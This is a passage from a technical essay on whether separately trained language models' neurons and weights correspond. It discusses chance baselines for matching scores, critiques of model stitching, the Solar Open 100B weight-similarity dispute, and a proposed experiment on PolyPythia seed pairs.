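The other reading is that only the functions correspond. Two blocks might change the residual stream in nearly the same way on ordinary text but use unrelated neurons to do it, as $f$ and $g$ do. The small share of universal neurons supports this reading. So do the bands of corresponding layers found by Sudakov and colleagues, if they reflect computations that one model spreads over more layers than the other. If this reading is right, a better search would not find a weight alignment, and stitching maps would be the most one could hope for.

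The strongest evidence against the second reading is that learned matching removed nine tenths of the loss barrier between two small GPT-2 models. This result would be surprising if their weights were unrelated, because the test averages the weights directly. It could still fit with a low share of universal neurons if averaging mainly requires the most important neurons to match, or if many pairs match moderately without reaching the threshold. Counting universal neurons in a pair that has already been aligned would help to separate these possibilities. The answer may also differ between parts of the model. Attention heads may correspond as subspaces, while most feed-forward neurons may correspond only through the function they compute together.

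## How much apparent alignment comes from chance or from fitting

A matching algorithm returns a match even when two networks have nothing in common. The assignment step still pairs up their neurons, and the Procrustes step still finds the best-fitting rotation. The score comes out above zero because the algorithm keeps the best of many candidates. A correlation of 0.3 between paired neurons, or a cosine similarity of 0.3 between rotated weights, therefore means little unless we know what score the same procedure gives for unrelated models.

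### The best match among unrelated neurons

Take one neuron in model A and $N$ neurons in model B that have nothing to do with it, and record all of them on $T$ samples of text. If the samples are independent and the values are roughly normal, the measured correlation between A's neuron and any one of B's is also roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt T$. The probability that it exceeds some level $t$ is at most about $e^{-Tt^2/2}$. Among $N$ candidates, the expected number above $t$ is then at most about $N$ times this, which falls to one when

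$$N e^{-Tt^2/2}=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{T}}$$

When N candidates are unrelated to the target, the best match still has a correlation of roughly √(2 ln N / n) by chance, where n is the number of samples. For 4,096 candidates, that is 0.41 with 100 samples and 0.09 with 2,000. These estimates are slightly high, and the average best match is nearer 0.36 and 0.08. The number of candidates matters little because the formula uses only its logarithm, but halving the chance level takes four times as many samples.

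Cui and colleagues matched channels over 2,000 texts, with one row of activations per text. If the source model had 4,096 channels, the best match for each target channel would have a correlation of about 0.09 by chance alone. Verma and Elbayad used about 100,000 sentences, and a layer of BERT-base has 3,072 neurons, so the best match by chance would have a correlation of only 0.013, even if each sentence counts as a single sample. Their correlations of up to 0.3 are low, but too high to be sampling noise.

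Both assumptions tend to fail in ways that raise the chance level. Neighbouring tokens are not independent samples. Suppose each neuron's value at one token has a correlation of 0.9 with its value at the next, and that this decays geometrically with distance. The variance of the measured correlation is then larger by a factor of $(1+0.81)/(1-0.81)\approx9.5$, so 2,000 tokens are equivalent to about 210 independent ones, and the best chance match rises from 0.09 to 0.28.

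Neurons that are usually inactive cause a worse problem. If every neuron is active on just one of the 2,000 tokens, any two neurons have a 1 in 2,000 chance of sharing that token, in which case their correlation is exactly 1. A neuron compared with 4,096 candidates then has an 87% chance of at least one perfect match. Real neurons are rarely this sparse, but shuffling the samples is still a better way to estimate the chance level than the formula.

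More text reduces sampling noise but doesn't remove every source of spurious agreement. With the 100 million tokens that Gurnee and colleagues used, the best match among 98,304 unrelated neurons would have a correlation of only 0.0005. But two networks that process the same text are never fully independent, because both respond to features such as punctuation and common words. Gurnee and colleagues accounted for this by comparing each neuron with randomly rotated neurons.

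### What the best rotation achieves on random matrices

Weights need a different calculation. Let $A$ and $B$ be two matrices with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, whose entries are all independent with mean zero and variance one. Each row stands for one weight vector in the coordinates of the residual stream. After the best rotation, the cosine similarity between the two matrices is

$$\max_{O^\top O=I}\frac{\mathrm{tr}(O^\top B^\top A)}{\|A\|_F\|B\|_F}=\frac{\|B^\top A\|_*}{\|A\|_F\|B\|_F}$$

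where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Each norm in the denominator is close to $\sqrt{nd}$, so their product is about $nd$. Each entry of $B^\top A$ is a sum of $n$ independent products and has variance $n$. If $n$ is much larger than $d$, these entries behave like independent normal numbers. The $d$ singular values of such a matrix lie between 0 and $2\sqrt{nd}$ and follow the quarter-circle law, a standard result on random matrices, which gives them an average of $\frac{8}{3\pi}\sqrt{nd}\approx0.85\sqrt{nd}$. The similarity is therefore

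$$\frac{d\times0.85\sqrt{nd}}{nd}=0.85\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

Two random matrices with ten times as many rows as columns have a similarity of 0.27. The approximation gets worse as $n$ approaches $d$. For square matrices it gives 0.85, but the correct value is 0.75. With a single row the similarity is always 1, because a rotation can take any vector to any other vector of the same length.

A rotation fitted to more vectors produces less similarity by chance, which is a good reason to require one rotation for the whole network. In the small GPT-2-style models of Theus and colleagues, one feed-forward block has 4,096 incoming and outgoing weight vectors of 512 numbers each. A rotation fitted to that block alone would reach a similarity of 0.30 by chance. A rotation fitted to all of the roughly 87,000 vectors from the embeddings, neurons and heads would reach less than 0.07.

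A larger width also raises the chance level. For the token embeddings alone, two unrelated models would score about 0.09 with 50,257 tokens and a width of 512. Two unrelated models with the 32,000 tokens and width of 4,096 in Llama-2-7B would score 0.30. A reader comparing the raw scores could conclude that larger models align better, when only the matrix shapes differ.

The calculation assumes that the order of the rows is known. If the procedure also searches for an order of the neurons, the chance level is higher. The calculation also assumes zero mean, and a nonzero mean can raise the similarity too. Suppose that all the rows of each matrix share an offset that accounts for half of their squared length. Rotating one matrix's offset onto the other's then gives a similarity of at least 0.5, even if the rows have nothing else in common.

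### How free the fitted map is

A rotation of 512 coordinates has $512\times511/2=130{,}816$ free parameters, about 0.3% of the roughly 45 million weights in one of the small GPT-2-style models. This weight count assumes that the model uses a single matrix for embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does. The number of free parameters matters less than the fact that a rotation applied consistently throughout a model cannot change the model's function.

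An affine stitching map of the same width has 262,656 parameters, only twice as many, but it can amplify some directions, erase others and merge several into one. The joined model may then do something that neither original could. At a width of 4,096, the map has 16.8 million parameters. A nonlinear network trained on the task loss has even more freedom, since it can learn part of the task itself.

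The simplest problem is overfitting. An affine map with $d$ inputs, fitted by least squares to $T$ samples, explains about $d/T$ of the variance of pure noise. With 512 inputs and 1,000 samples, it would appear to explain 51%, but its squared error on new text would be about twice that of a constant guess.

Even rotations become meaningless if one allows too many of them. Suppose that each weight matrix gets its own rotation on the input side and another on the output side. The best cosine similarity is then

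$$\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i(A)\,\sigma_i(B)}{\|A\|_F\|B\|_F}$$

with the singular values $\sigma_i$ of each matrix in descending order. It no longer depends on which directions the matrices read from or write to. Two large random matrices of the same shape have almost the same singular values, so they would score close to 1.

Even when it preserves each model's function, learned matching might lower the averaged model's loss without aligning the two models. It adjusts the rotation to reduce that loss, and it might do so by moving the two models' weights into separate directions, where they interfere less. That would be the side-by-side effect of Ito and colleagues rather than alignment. Weight matching can't benefit in this way, because it brings the weights closer together, and it removed most of the barrier between the small GPT-2-style models. It is less clear that the further improvement from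 learning reflects alignment. One could check this by running the same training on a second model with scrambled weights.

### Stitching random noise into a trained network

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed how much a stitching map can achieve when it is trained on task loss. They froze two image classifiers and trained only a linear layer between them, with a normalization step on either side. The usual rule counts two networks as compatible if the joined network is at least as accurate as the one that supplies its final layers.

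In their cleanest experiment, the researchers joined a network that had learned to classify plain patches of colour to one that had learned to classify greyscale handwritten digits. The colour network had never seen a digit, and they trained and tested the joined network on colour patches, so no information about digits could leak through. The joined network was 100% accurate wherever they joined the two, compared with the digit network's 99% on digits.

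They then replaced the first network's activations with artificial ones. They made a random vector for each class, added noise to produce thousands of samples, and fed these to the map. The table gives the accuracy for this setup with a network trained on ImageNet, and for two of their other combinations.

| First part | Last part | Before block 1 | Block 3 | Block 5 | Final layer | Second network alone |
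|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise | ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | Birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet without useful texture | ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

The last row shows that stitching can also fail. Smith and colleagues think this is most likely because the first network was poor at its own task. They attribute the successes to the classes forming well-separated clusters, and accuracy fell when they added enough noise to blur those clusters.

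In a space of $d$ dimensions, an affine map can send any $d+1$ points in general position to any $d+1$ targets, so it can move ten cluster centres to wherever the second network represents its ten classes. In one experiment, stitching a digit network to itself even turned each 0 into a 1, each 1 into a 2 and so on, and this worked best in the later layers.

Next-token prediction is harder to fit in this way, because a map between streams of 512 or 4,096 numbers cannot freely place clusters for 50,000 tokens. A multiple-choice benchmark is even easier to fit than ten digits, because it has only four answer letters. Chen and colleagues fitted their language-model maps to activations and kept the next-token loss as a test, which avoided the most direct way of getting a false positive.

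That precaution may not be enough. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) accept the critique in their reply, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, but found the same failure when they trained the map to reproduce activations. They joined several networks to one ordinary image classifier. One network was trained on pictures with an added pixel whose colour revealed the class, and it scored barely above chance on normal pictures. Its deep layers still measured as highly similar to the ordinary classifier's under standard stitching.

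Their remedy tests whether the two networks ignore the same differences between inputs. For every training picture, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents the original. They then train the map on these synthetic pictures to predict the second network's response to each one. If the second network also treats the synthetic pictures like the originals, the map works on real pictures. If the second network relies on other cues, it responds differently to the synthetic pictures, and the map fails on real ones.

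Under this test, the similarity of the network that relied on the pixel quickly fell to chance. A network joined to itself did best, followed by one with a different seed, then one first trained without labels. When Athanasiadis and colleagues used the true labels as targets instead, the synthetic pictures gave much the same results as real ones, so poor picture quality can't explain the drop.

They tested only image classifiers and acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check against. The method would need some adapting for language models, because one can't adjust words gradually. One could adjust the embedding vectors instead, though the result might not resemble any real text.

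Unlike a stitching layer, a function-preserving transformation cannot turn a 0 into a 1 or make a digit network classify colours. A low barrier after such a transformation is therefore better evidence of correspondence than a successful stitch, provided that the barrier is also lower than the one for unrelated models.

### Why larger models can look more alike

Greater width and greater depth can each raise similarity scores even when two models have nothing in common (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*).

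The effect of width is easiest to see in centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between activations. For $n$ samples, with the centered activations of the two models as the rows of $X$ and $Y$, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Gröger and colleagues prove that the numerator does not vanish for independent activations, and that the resulting baseline grows in proportion to $d/n$ when $d/n$ is small. For independent normal entries and two models of equal width $d$, the score is about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.5 with as many dimensions as samples and 0.89 with eight times as many. Real activations are concentrated in fewer directions, so their baseline is usually lower, but it still depends on the model.

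Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which is another case of the best-of-$N$ problem. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B have 1,280. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller, but there are still more chances of a high score when the models are deeper.

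To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which sample in one model goes with which sample in the other, then compute the score again. They repeat this 200 times and find the threshold $\tau$ that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

for a measure with a maximum of 1. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 therefore becomes 0.20. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, they apply the same shuffle to all the layers, take the maximum again, and set the threshold from those maxima. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum would leave some of the inflation in place.

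They applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 images with matching text. The original hypothesis predicts that more capable language models are more similar to vision models. The table shows how strongly each measure tracked the language model's capability before and after calibration.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
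| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The last measure is the share of a sample's ten nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its ten nearest in the other. For independent activations, the expected share is $10/1023$, or about 1%, whatever the width. The trend in this measure survived, and a similar one appeared with video models, but the agreement on how far apart those neighbours are disappeared. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall geometry. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models with the same geometry would have the same neighbours, but models can share neighbours without sharing a geometry.

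Shared neighbours support weight alignment much less than a shared geometry would, because two models can have the same neighbours even when no rotation or linear map connects their activations. But these pairs each compare a text model with an image model, and the experiment tested whether similarity grows with capability. It did not establish how closely two language models match, so their scores need the same calibration.

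### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

In January 2026, a weight similarity read without the right baseline led to a public dispute. The South Korean company Upstage had released Solar Open 100B on 30 December as part of a government programme to build national AI models. The programme requires developers to start from random weights, according to KoreaTechDesk. Within two days, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had copied and fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

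His main evidence was the learned scale factors in the normalization layers. The newspaper Dong-A Ilbo (동아일보) reports in *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026) that he found a cosine similarity of 0.989 and said that independent models should score about 0.38. ZDNet Korea's *뿔난 업스테이지, '솔라 오픈 100B' 中 모델 파생 의혹에 공개 검증 '맞불'* reports that he also found the same layer to be more similar across the two models than different layers were within one model. But different layers of one model do different jobs, so the relevant baseline is the same layer in two models known to be independent. Upstage replied that Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5-MoE also gave similarities of 99%.

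The reason is simple. Developers usually initialize these scale factors at 1, and training often leaves them clustered around a common positive value. For two independent vectors whose entries have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+s^2}$$

Two unrelated vectors whose entries have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. A value of 0.38 would require a standard deviation larger than the mean. Pearson correlation subtracts each vector's mean first, so it is near zero for the same two vectors. Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University, recommended using Pearson correlation to compare the two models' scale factors, and the result was close to zero.

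Ko apologized after Upstage held a public session to defend the model. He acknowledged that the cosine similarity of these values alone could not show whether the models shared weights (SBS, *'업스테이지 도용 주장' 사이오닉AI 사과…"검증 엄밀하지 못해"*).

One of Upstage's arguments was also weak. According to Digital Today, its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, argued that because the normalization weights make up about 0.0004% of the model, the other 99.9996% was completely different. Comparing 0.0004% of the weights shows nothing about the rest. The training logs and checkpoints he presented at the session were much better evidence. The low Pearson correlation also supports Upstage's case, although a copy with reordered residual-stream coordinates would have a low correlation too. Ancestry tests like those of Zhu and colleagues, which give exact p-values for independence, are a sounder way to settle such a question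 from the weights.

### Null baselines and the errors they catch

Real models break the assumptions behind the chance formulas, so it is safer to run the whole alignment procedure on cases where there is nothing to find. Different baselines catch different errors:

- Replacing one model with an untrained model of the same design catches similarity that comes from the architecture, the tokenizer and the text. This matters most for activations, because two networks that read the same words have related activations before any training.
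- Scrambling the map catches scores and gains that don't depend on the correspondence. Shuffling the samples before fitting shows how high a search gets by luck. Shuffling the rows and columns of a finished map shows whether a merged model improves just because its weights changed by a certain amount. In the Solar case, shuffling the entries of one vector would have left the cosine similarity near 0.99 and exposed the problem immediately. Reordering a whole model's neurons consistently is not a valid baseline, since a sound method will undo it.
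- Random weights with the same spectrum catch scores that reflect only how strong a matrix's directions are, not which directions they are. To make them, one writes each matrix as $U\Sigma V^\top$, keeps the singular values in $\Sigma$, and replaces $U$ and $V$ with random orthogonal matrices. An untrained model can't do this job, because training changes the singular values.
- Held-out text catches a map that has memorized its sample. It should include a different kind of text from the one used for fitting. Passing this test isn't sufficient, since the network that sorted colour patches with a digit reader's last layers got its 100% on held-out data.

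## Designing an experiment that could decide the question

A group with a few GPUs could settle much of the question using models that already exist. The PolyPythias include ten runs at 160 million parameters and ten at 410 million, which gives 45 pairs within each size and 100 pairs across sizes. The two sizes share a tokenizer, a training corpus and 64-dimensional attention heads. They differ in the width of the residual stream (768 and 1,024 dimensions) and in depth (12 and 24 layers).

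### Why 45 pairs are not 45 observations

Each run belongs to nine of the 45 pairs, so one odd run affects a fifth of the data. To see how much this matters, write the alignment score of runs $i$ and $j$ as

$$s_{ij}=\mu+a_i+a_j+e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score, $a_i$ is how well run $i$ aligns with other runs in general, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to the pair. If $a$ and $e$ have variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the mean over all pairs of $n$ runs has variance

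$$\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{n}+\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n(n-1)}$$

With ten runs and both variances equal to $\sigma^2$, this is $0.42\sigma^2$. Treating the 45 pairs as independent would give $0.067\sigma^2$, making the error bars about 2.5 times too narrow.

Resampling runs instead of pairs fixes this. The procedure is to draw ten runs with replacement, average the scores of all pairs among them except those that pair a run with itself, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval. For pairs across sizes, ten runs are drawn from each size. Because ten runs is still a small number, it is worth leaving out each run in turn to check whether the result depends on any one of them.

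The same formula shows that most of the pairs are unnecessary. Arranging the ten runs in a ring and aligning only neighbours gives ten pairs, with every run in two of them. The variance is then $0.50\sigma^2$, and the error bars are only 9% wider than with all 45 pairs. This saves a lot of computing, since Li and Shen needed between several hours and a day on one A6000, a workstation GPU, to learn the alignment of a small Pythia pair. One could run weight matching on every pair and learned matching only on the ring.

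Dropping the two 410M runs with loss spikes leaves 80 pairs of a 160M run and a 410M run. Van der Wal and colleagues released a pre-shuffled dataset for each seed, so two runs with the same seed number probably read the same batches. Eight of the 80 pairs share a seed number. If they align better than the other 72, data order contributes to the score.

### The order of work

The pairs should go from easiest to hardest, because a failure is informative only if the method has already passed the easier steps.

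| Pair to align | What researchers have done | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A model and a disguised copy | Zhu and colleagues and Sweeney matched scrambled models | The code or the search is faulty, and no later result counts |
| A model and its pruned descendant | Zhu and colleagues matched neurons and layers, without fitting one map to the whole network | The method can't handle different shapes, so only same-size pairs are worth trying |
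| Two seeds of one size | Theus and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues aligned small GPT-2-style models | Few weights correspond, or the search misses them; failures on harder pairs would add nothing |
| Two sizes | Theus and colleagues aligned small image classifiers | Size is itself an obstacle, if the earlier steps worked |
| Two families | Cui and colleagues merged Llama and Qwen models, without a scrambled control | Data, design or tokenizer is an obstacle |

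The disguised copy, a rotated and reordered version of one run, is an easy test because the two versions' token embeddings differ only by the rotation, which a single Procrustes step can find. Matching an earlier checkpoint of the same run to the final model is harder. Each run has 154 checkpoints, so one can disguise the model from step 100,000, 50,000 or 10,000 and see where the method fails. One can also create a partial match by overwriting a quarter of the neurons in an unrelated run with disguised neurons from the first. If weight matching finds that quarter but finds nothing between two unmodified runs trained from different seeds, the share of neurons that match closely between those runs is probably well below a quarter.

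Public pruned models exist, but making one gives exactly the right shapes. This means pruning the model from a 410M run to the dimensions of the 160M model, then training it on 10 billion tokens, which takes roughly seven hours on an H100 under the earlier assumptions.

The seed step may prove harder than the GPT-2 results suggest. Li and Shen found that weight matching barely lowered the barrier on Pythia 160M, from 6.28 to 6.04, and raised it at 410M, from 4.99 to 5.65. Each pair has one model trained on the standard data and one trained on a deduplicated version, and Li and Shen don't say whether the two started from the same random weights. If they did, many neurons might already be in matching order, and weight matching would have fewer to reorder. Comparing the public checkpoints from step 0 would show within minutes whether the starting weights were the same.

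For the last step, Pythia-1B and the first OLMo-1B are better matched than Llama and Qwen. Both have 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, and OLMo's tokenizer is a slightly modified version of Pythia's. Testing a change of data separately from a change of design would also help. Li and Shen aligned two 1.8-billion-parameter models of the same design, one trained on the Pile and the other on educational web pages. Alignment lowered the barrier from 7.50 to 0.55, which is still higher than for any of their Pythia pairs above 14 million parameters.

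### Testing the barrier on other text

The results for the largest Pythia pair suggest that learned matching can lower the loss partly by fitting its training text. Li and Shen fitted the alignment to training text from WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on WikiText's test set. The two 6.9B models have perplexities of 13.22 and 12.98, and the midpoint after alignment has 15.71, which gives the reported barrier of 0.18. But a tenth of the way from either model to the other, perplexity drops to 9.72 and 9.80, much better than both originals. Without alignment, mixtures at those points are worse than the originals.

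This is probably because moving a tenth of the way towards model B adds a small update to model A, and training can fit the rotation so that this update lowers the loss on WikiText. A rotation of 4,096 coordinates has 8.4 million free parameters. The midpoint probably benefits from the same fitting. Its loss is 0.48 above the two best points.

The merged models also lost much of their ability. At a billion parameters the barrier was only 0.23, but accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 83.90 to 64.40. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense where guessing scores 50, it fell from 70.95 to 56.42, only slightly above the 54.35 from averaging without alignment. Li and Shen say that low barriers on WikiText do not yet imply that merged models still perform well on tasks, and suggest that more training might help.

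A fair test would fit the map on the models' own training corpus and measure the barrier on a different kind of text and on tasks. It would also fine-tune each original model on the text used for fitting and use the fine-tuned models' losses as the endpoints, so that the mixture gains no advantage from having seen that text.

Even a fair test leaves open whether the two models work in the same way, as the side-by-side effect in Ito and colleagues' wide networks shows. Most research on mechanisms and barriers supports inferring different mechanisms from a high barrier. Juneja and colleagues reported in 2022 that BERT models fine-tuned on the same task fell into clusters that used different strategies, with low barriers within clusters and high ones between them. Lubana and colleagues argued that models with no low-loss straight path between them rely on different mechanisms, though a curved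 path may still connect them. Neither result shows that a low barrier implies a shared mechanism, especially when the alignment was trained to lower the barrier. It would help to include test sentences on which different strategies give different answers, and to measure the loss on those separately.

### Transplanting matched neurons

Transplanting tests individual neurons more directly than averaging does. Take some neurons from model A, rotate their weights into model B's coordinates, and put each one in the place of its counterpart in B. Then measure how much B's loss rises. For comparison, put the same neurons in the wrong places. With $\Delta$ for the rise in loss, the transplant score is

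$$T=1-\frac{\Delta_{\text{matched}}}{\Delta_{\text{scrambled}}}$$

If the loss rises by 0.1 with the right match and by 0.5 with a scrambled one, $T$ is 0.8.

Replacing a random half of the neurons in a block tests the matching, because the right match leaves one neuron for each job, while a scrambled match leaves some jobs with two neurons and others with none. Replacing all the neurons doesn't test it, because the matched and scrambled versions differ only in the order of their neurons and so compute the same thing.

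Comparing the two versions would also help to decide whether individual neurons correspond or only the functions of whole blocks do. If B still works with a whole block from A but not with half of one, the blocks compute much the same function with different neurons. The comparison also works across sizes, since a rectangular map lets neurons from the 160M model replace their counterparts in the 410M model. No one seems to have published this comparison for separately trained language models.

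### Predicting which heads matter

An alignment would be most useful to interpretability researchers if it could find a known mechanism in a new model. This is easy to test because the prediction can be right or wrong. Researchers would score the attention heads of one run for some behaviour, use the alignment to predict their counterparts in another run, and record the predictions before examining the second run. They would then ablate (remove the contribution of) the predicted heads and measure how much the behaviour weakens.

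Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied a suitable behaviour in Pythia models: telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word. In "marinated lamb", the cue "marinated" shows that the lamb is food. They scored each attention head by how strongly it attends from the ambiguous word to the cue. Ablating the heads they had singled out made both the 14M and 410M models worse at telling senses apart, and the effect was larger at 14M. In the 410M model, most of the high-scoring heads were in layers 1 to 4, and some were in layers 22 to 24.

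The baseline should be random heads at the same depths as the predicted ones, because knowing the right depth already makes guessing much easier. The 410M model has 384 heads. Suppose five of them matter in each run, and the map names five. Someone choosing five at random from the whole model would get two or more right about once in 750 tries. Someone who knew that the important heads were all in layers 1 to 4, and chose only from the 64 heads there, would do so about once in 22.

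The test also needs an upper limit, which is the damage from ablating heads found by searching the second run directly. If ablating those heads does little damage, other heads can probably compensate for them, and the test can't distinguish a good map from a bad one.

The cue normally comes just before the ambiguous word, so a head that always attends to the previous word will also score well. Rivière and Trott therefore also used sentences with a phrase such as "kind of" between the cue and the ambiguous word. Few heads in the 14M model handled such changes, but several in the 410M model did, so the 410M runs and the altered sentences are the better choice. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, would be an easier first target. Van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that these heads form at a similar stage of training in Pythia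 models of every size.

### Going around a cycle of models

If units correspond, mapping model A to B, B to C and C back to A should return each unit to itself. This test, called cycle consistency, needs no text. A random matching returns only one neuron per layer to itself on average, out of 3,072 in the 160M model. For the residual stream, if $R$ is the product of the three rotations, the mean of its diagonal entries, $\mathrm{tr}(R)/768$, is 1 for a perfect return and typically within about 0.001 of zero for random rotations.

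Published matchings often fail this test. Crisostomi shows that fitting a separate permutation for each pair can produce cycles that turn a model into a different one, in another basin of the loss. The map from A to B may not even be the inverse of the map from B to A. Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *C²M³* by giving each model a single permutation into a common order, so that every cycle returns to its starting point. They report that this helps when merging three or more networks. But maps built this way pass the test even for unrelated models, so the three maps have to be fitted independently for a pass to count as evidence of correspondence.

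The return rate depends on which neurons are mismatched as well as how many. If each map matches 80% of neurons correctly, about 51% will return when the errors fall at random, but at least 80% will return when every map matches the same neurons correctly. A high return rate can also be misleading, because a method that paired neurons in order of size would return every neuron without having found any correspondence. Running the cycle on models whose neurons keep their sizes but have random directions would show how much of the return rate comes from size.

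A closely related property is transitivity, which is how well B and C agree after each is aligned to A. Weight matching does better on transitivity than learned matching. Ito and colleagues' analysis, as Theus and colleagues summarize it, suggests that this is because weight matching aligns the directions with the largest singular values, while learned matching may overfit to the loss around one particular pair. Aligning nine runs to a tenth run gives 36 further pairs on which to check transitivity.

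### A score relative to the seed ceiling

A raw score for two models of different sizes is hard to judge without knowing what two seeds achieve. Let $s$ be any measure of alignment and $n$ the value that the same procedure reaches on a null baseline of the same shape. The relative score is

$$S=\frac{s_{\text{pair}}-n_{\text{pair}}}{s_{\text{seed}}-n_{\text{seed}}}$$

It is 0 for a pair that aligns no better than chance and 1 for a pair that aligns as well as two seeds.

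For the loss barrier, a natural measure is the share that alignment removes. The two small GPT-2-style models of Theus and colleagues had a barrier of 4.35 with plain averaging, so learned matching and weight matching removed

$$1-\frac{0.41}{4.35}\approx0.91\qquad\text{and}\qquad1-\frac{1.57}{4.35}\approx0.64$$

These are the ceilings for the two methods on that pair. If weight matching removed 32% of the barrier for a harder pair, its relative score would be 0.5, assuming that both null baselines are zero. Dividing the same 32% by the ceiling for learned matching would give 0.35, so the numerator and denominator must come from the same method. The ceiling must also be well above zero. If weight matching does as badly on PolyPythia seeds as it did on Li and Shen's pairs, its relative score will be meaningless at these sizes.

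The barrier version needs more care when the widths differ, because the weights can't be averaged directly. The starting barrier then has to come from placing the small model in the large one at random. The zeros in the widened small model also create a barrier, even if the correspondence is perfect. The barrier between the home-made pruned model and its parent shows how large this effect is. Those two models do correspond, so any barrier between them must come from the difference in shape and the extra training.

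The matched share also depends on which model's units are counted. The 160M model has 36,864 feed-forward neurons and the 410M model has 98,304. If every neuron in the small model had a counterpart in the large one, the matched share would be 100% of the small model but only 37.5% of the large one. The relative score should count the small model's units, and the share of the large model should be a separate figure.

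### What each hypothesis predicts

| Measurement | Full correspondence | Shared subspace only | No correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier between aligned seeds | Near zero | Clearly below the scrambled baseline, but above zero | Same as the scrambled baseline |
| Transplanting half of a block's neurons | Little damage | As much damage as a scrambled match | As much damage as a scrambled match |
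| Ablating the predicted heads | As harmful as ablating heads found by direct search | Partly harmful, because other heads share the job | No more harmful than ablating random heads at the same depth |
| Cycle of three models | Most neurons return, and the rotation does too | Directions return to the shared subspace, but neurons do not return | About one neuron per layer returns |
| Relative score across sizes | Near 1 | Near 1 for subspaces, near 0 for neurons | Near 0 |

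Models whose blocks compute the same functions with unrelated neurons belong in the last column. Whole-block transplants would work between them, and only that result would distinguish them from models with nothing in common. Different parts of a model may fall in different columns, so attention heads and feed-forward blocks need separate results. The existing evidence from rotations and universal neurons fits the middle column best.

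### From 14 million parameters to 7 billion

The PolyPythias could also show whether alignment between seeds improves, stays the same or worsens as models get larger. One would compute the score at all five sizes, subtract each size's null baseline, and resample by run to get error bars on the trend. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of larger models reconverge faster, which suggests that alignment might improve with size.

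Li and Shen have already done part of this, with one pair per size. The table's last column gives the highest loss on the path minus the average of the lowest losses on either side of that peak, to allow for fitting to WikiText.

| Pair | Barrier without alignment | Barrier after alignment | Measured from the lowest points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 9.89 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 70M | 5.90 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
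| Pythia 160M | 6.28 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Pythia 410M | 4.99 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Pythia 1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 5.91 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 1.65 |

The barrier rises from 70M to 410M parameters and falls above that, but with one pair per size, these changes could easily be chance. Apart from the OLMo pair, the results show no sign that alignment gets worse as models grow from 410M to 7B.

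Anyone filling the gap between 1.4B and 6.9B should first check that the models are labelled correctly. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests models for traces of the order of their training data, and reports that the 2.8B Pythia model labelled as deduplicated is probably mislabelled. The model shows no sign of the deduplicated training order but a very clear sign of the standard one ($p \approx 10^{-60}$). Pairing it with the standard 2.8B model might mean aligning two models trained on identical data, or even a model with itself.

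Smaller models also get more training per parameter, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Every PolyPythia run used about 300 billion tokens, which is 21,000 per parameter at 14M and 730 at 410M. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, so the smallest models may align badly because they have degraded. Repeating the test at earlier checkpoints would help separate this effect from that of size. The 14M model reaches 730 tokens per parameter at about step 5,000, although its learning rate is still high then.

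A pair of 7-billion-parameter models that differ only in their seed would extend the test to 17 times the largest PolyPythia size. On the earlier assumptions, two runs of 210 billion tokens would cost about $30,000. Existing results near this size disagree. The barrier for the OLMo pair is more than eight times that for Pythia 6.9B, and neither pair is known to differ only in its seed. One new pair wouldn't show how much alignment varies between runs, so a failure might just reflect an unlucky run. A success that held up on other text and in the transplant test would be easier to interpret, because it would show that separately trained weights can correspond at a size people use.
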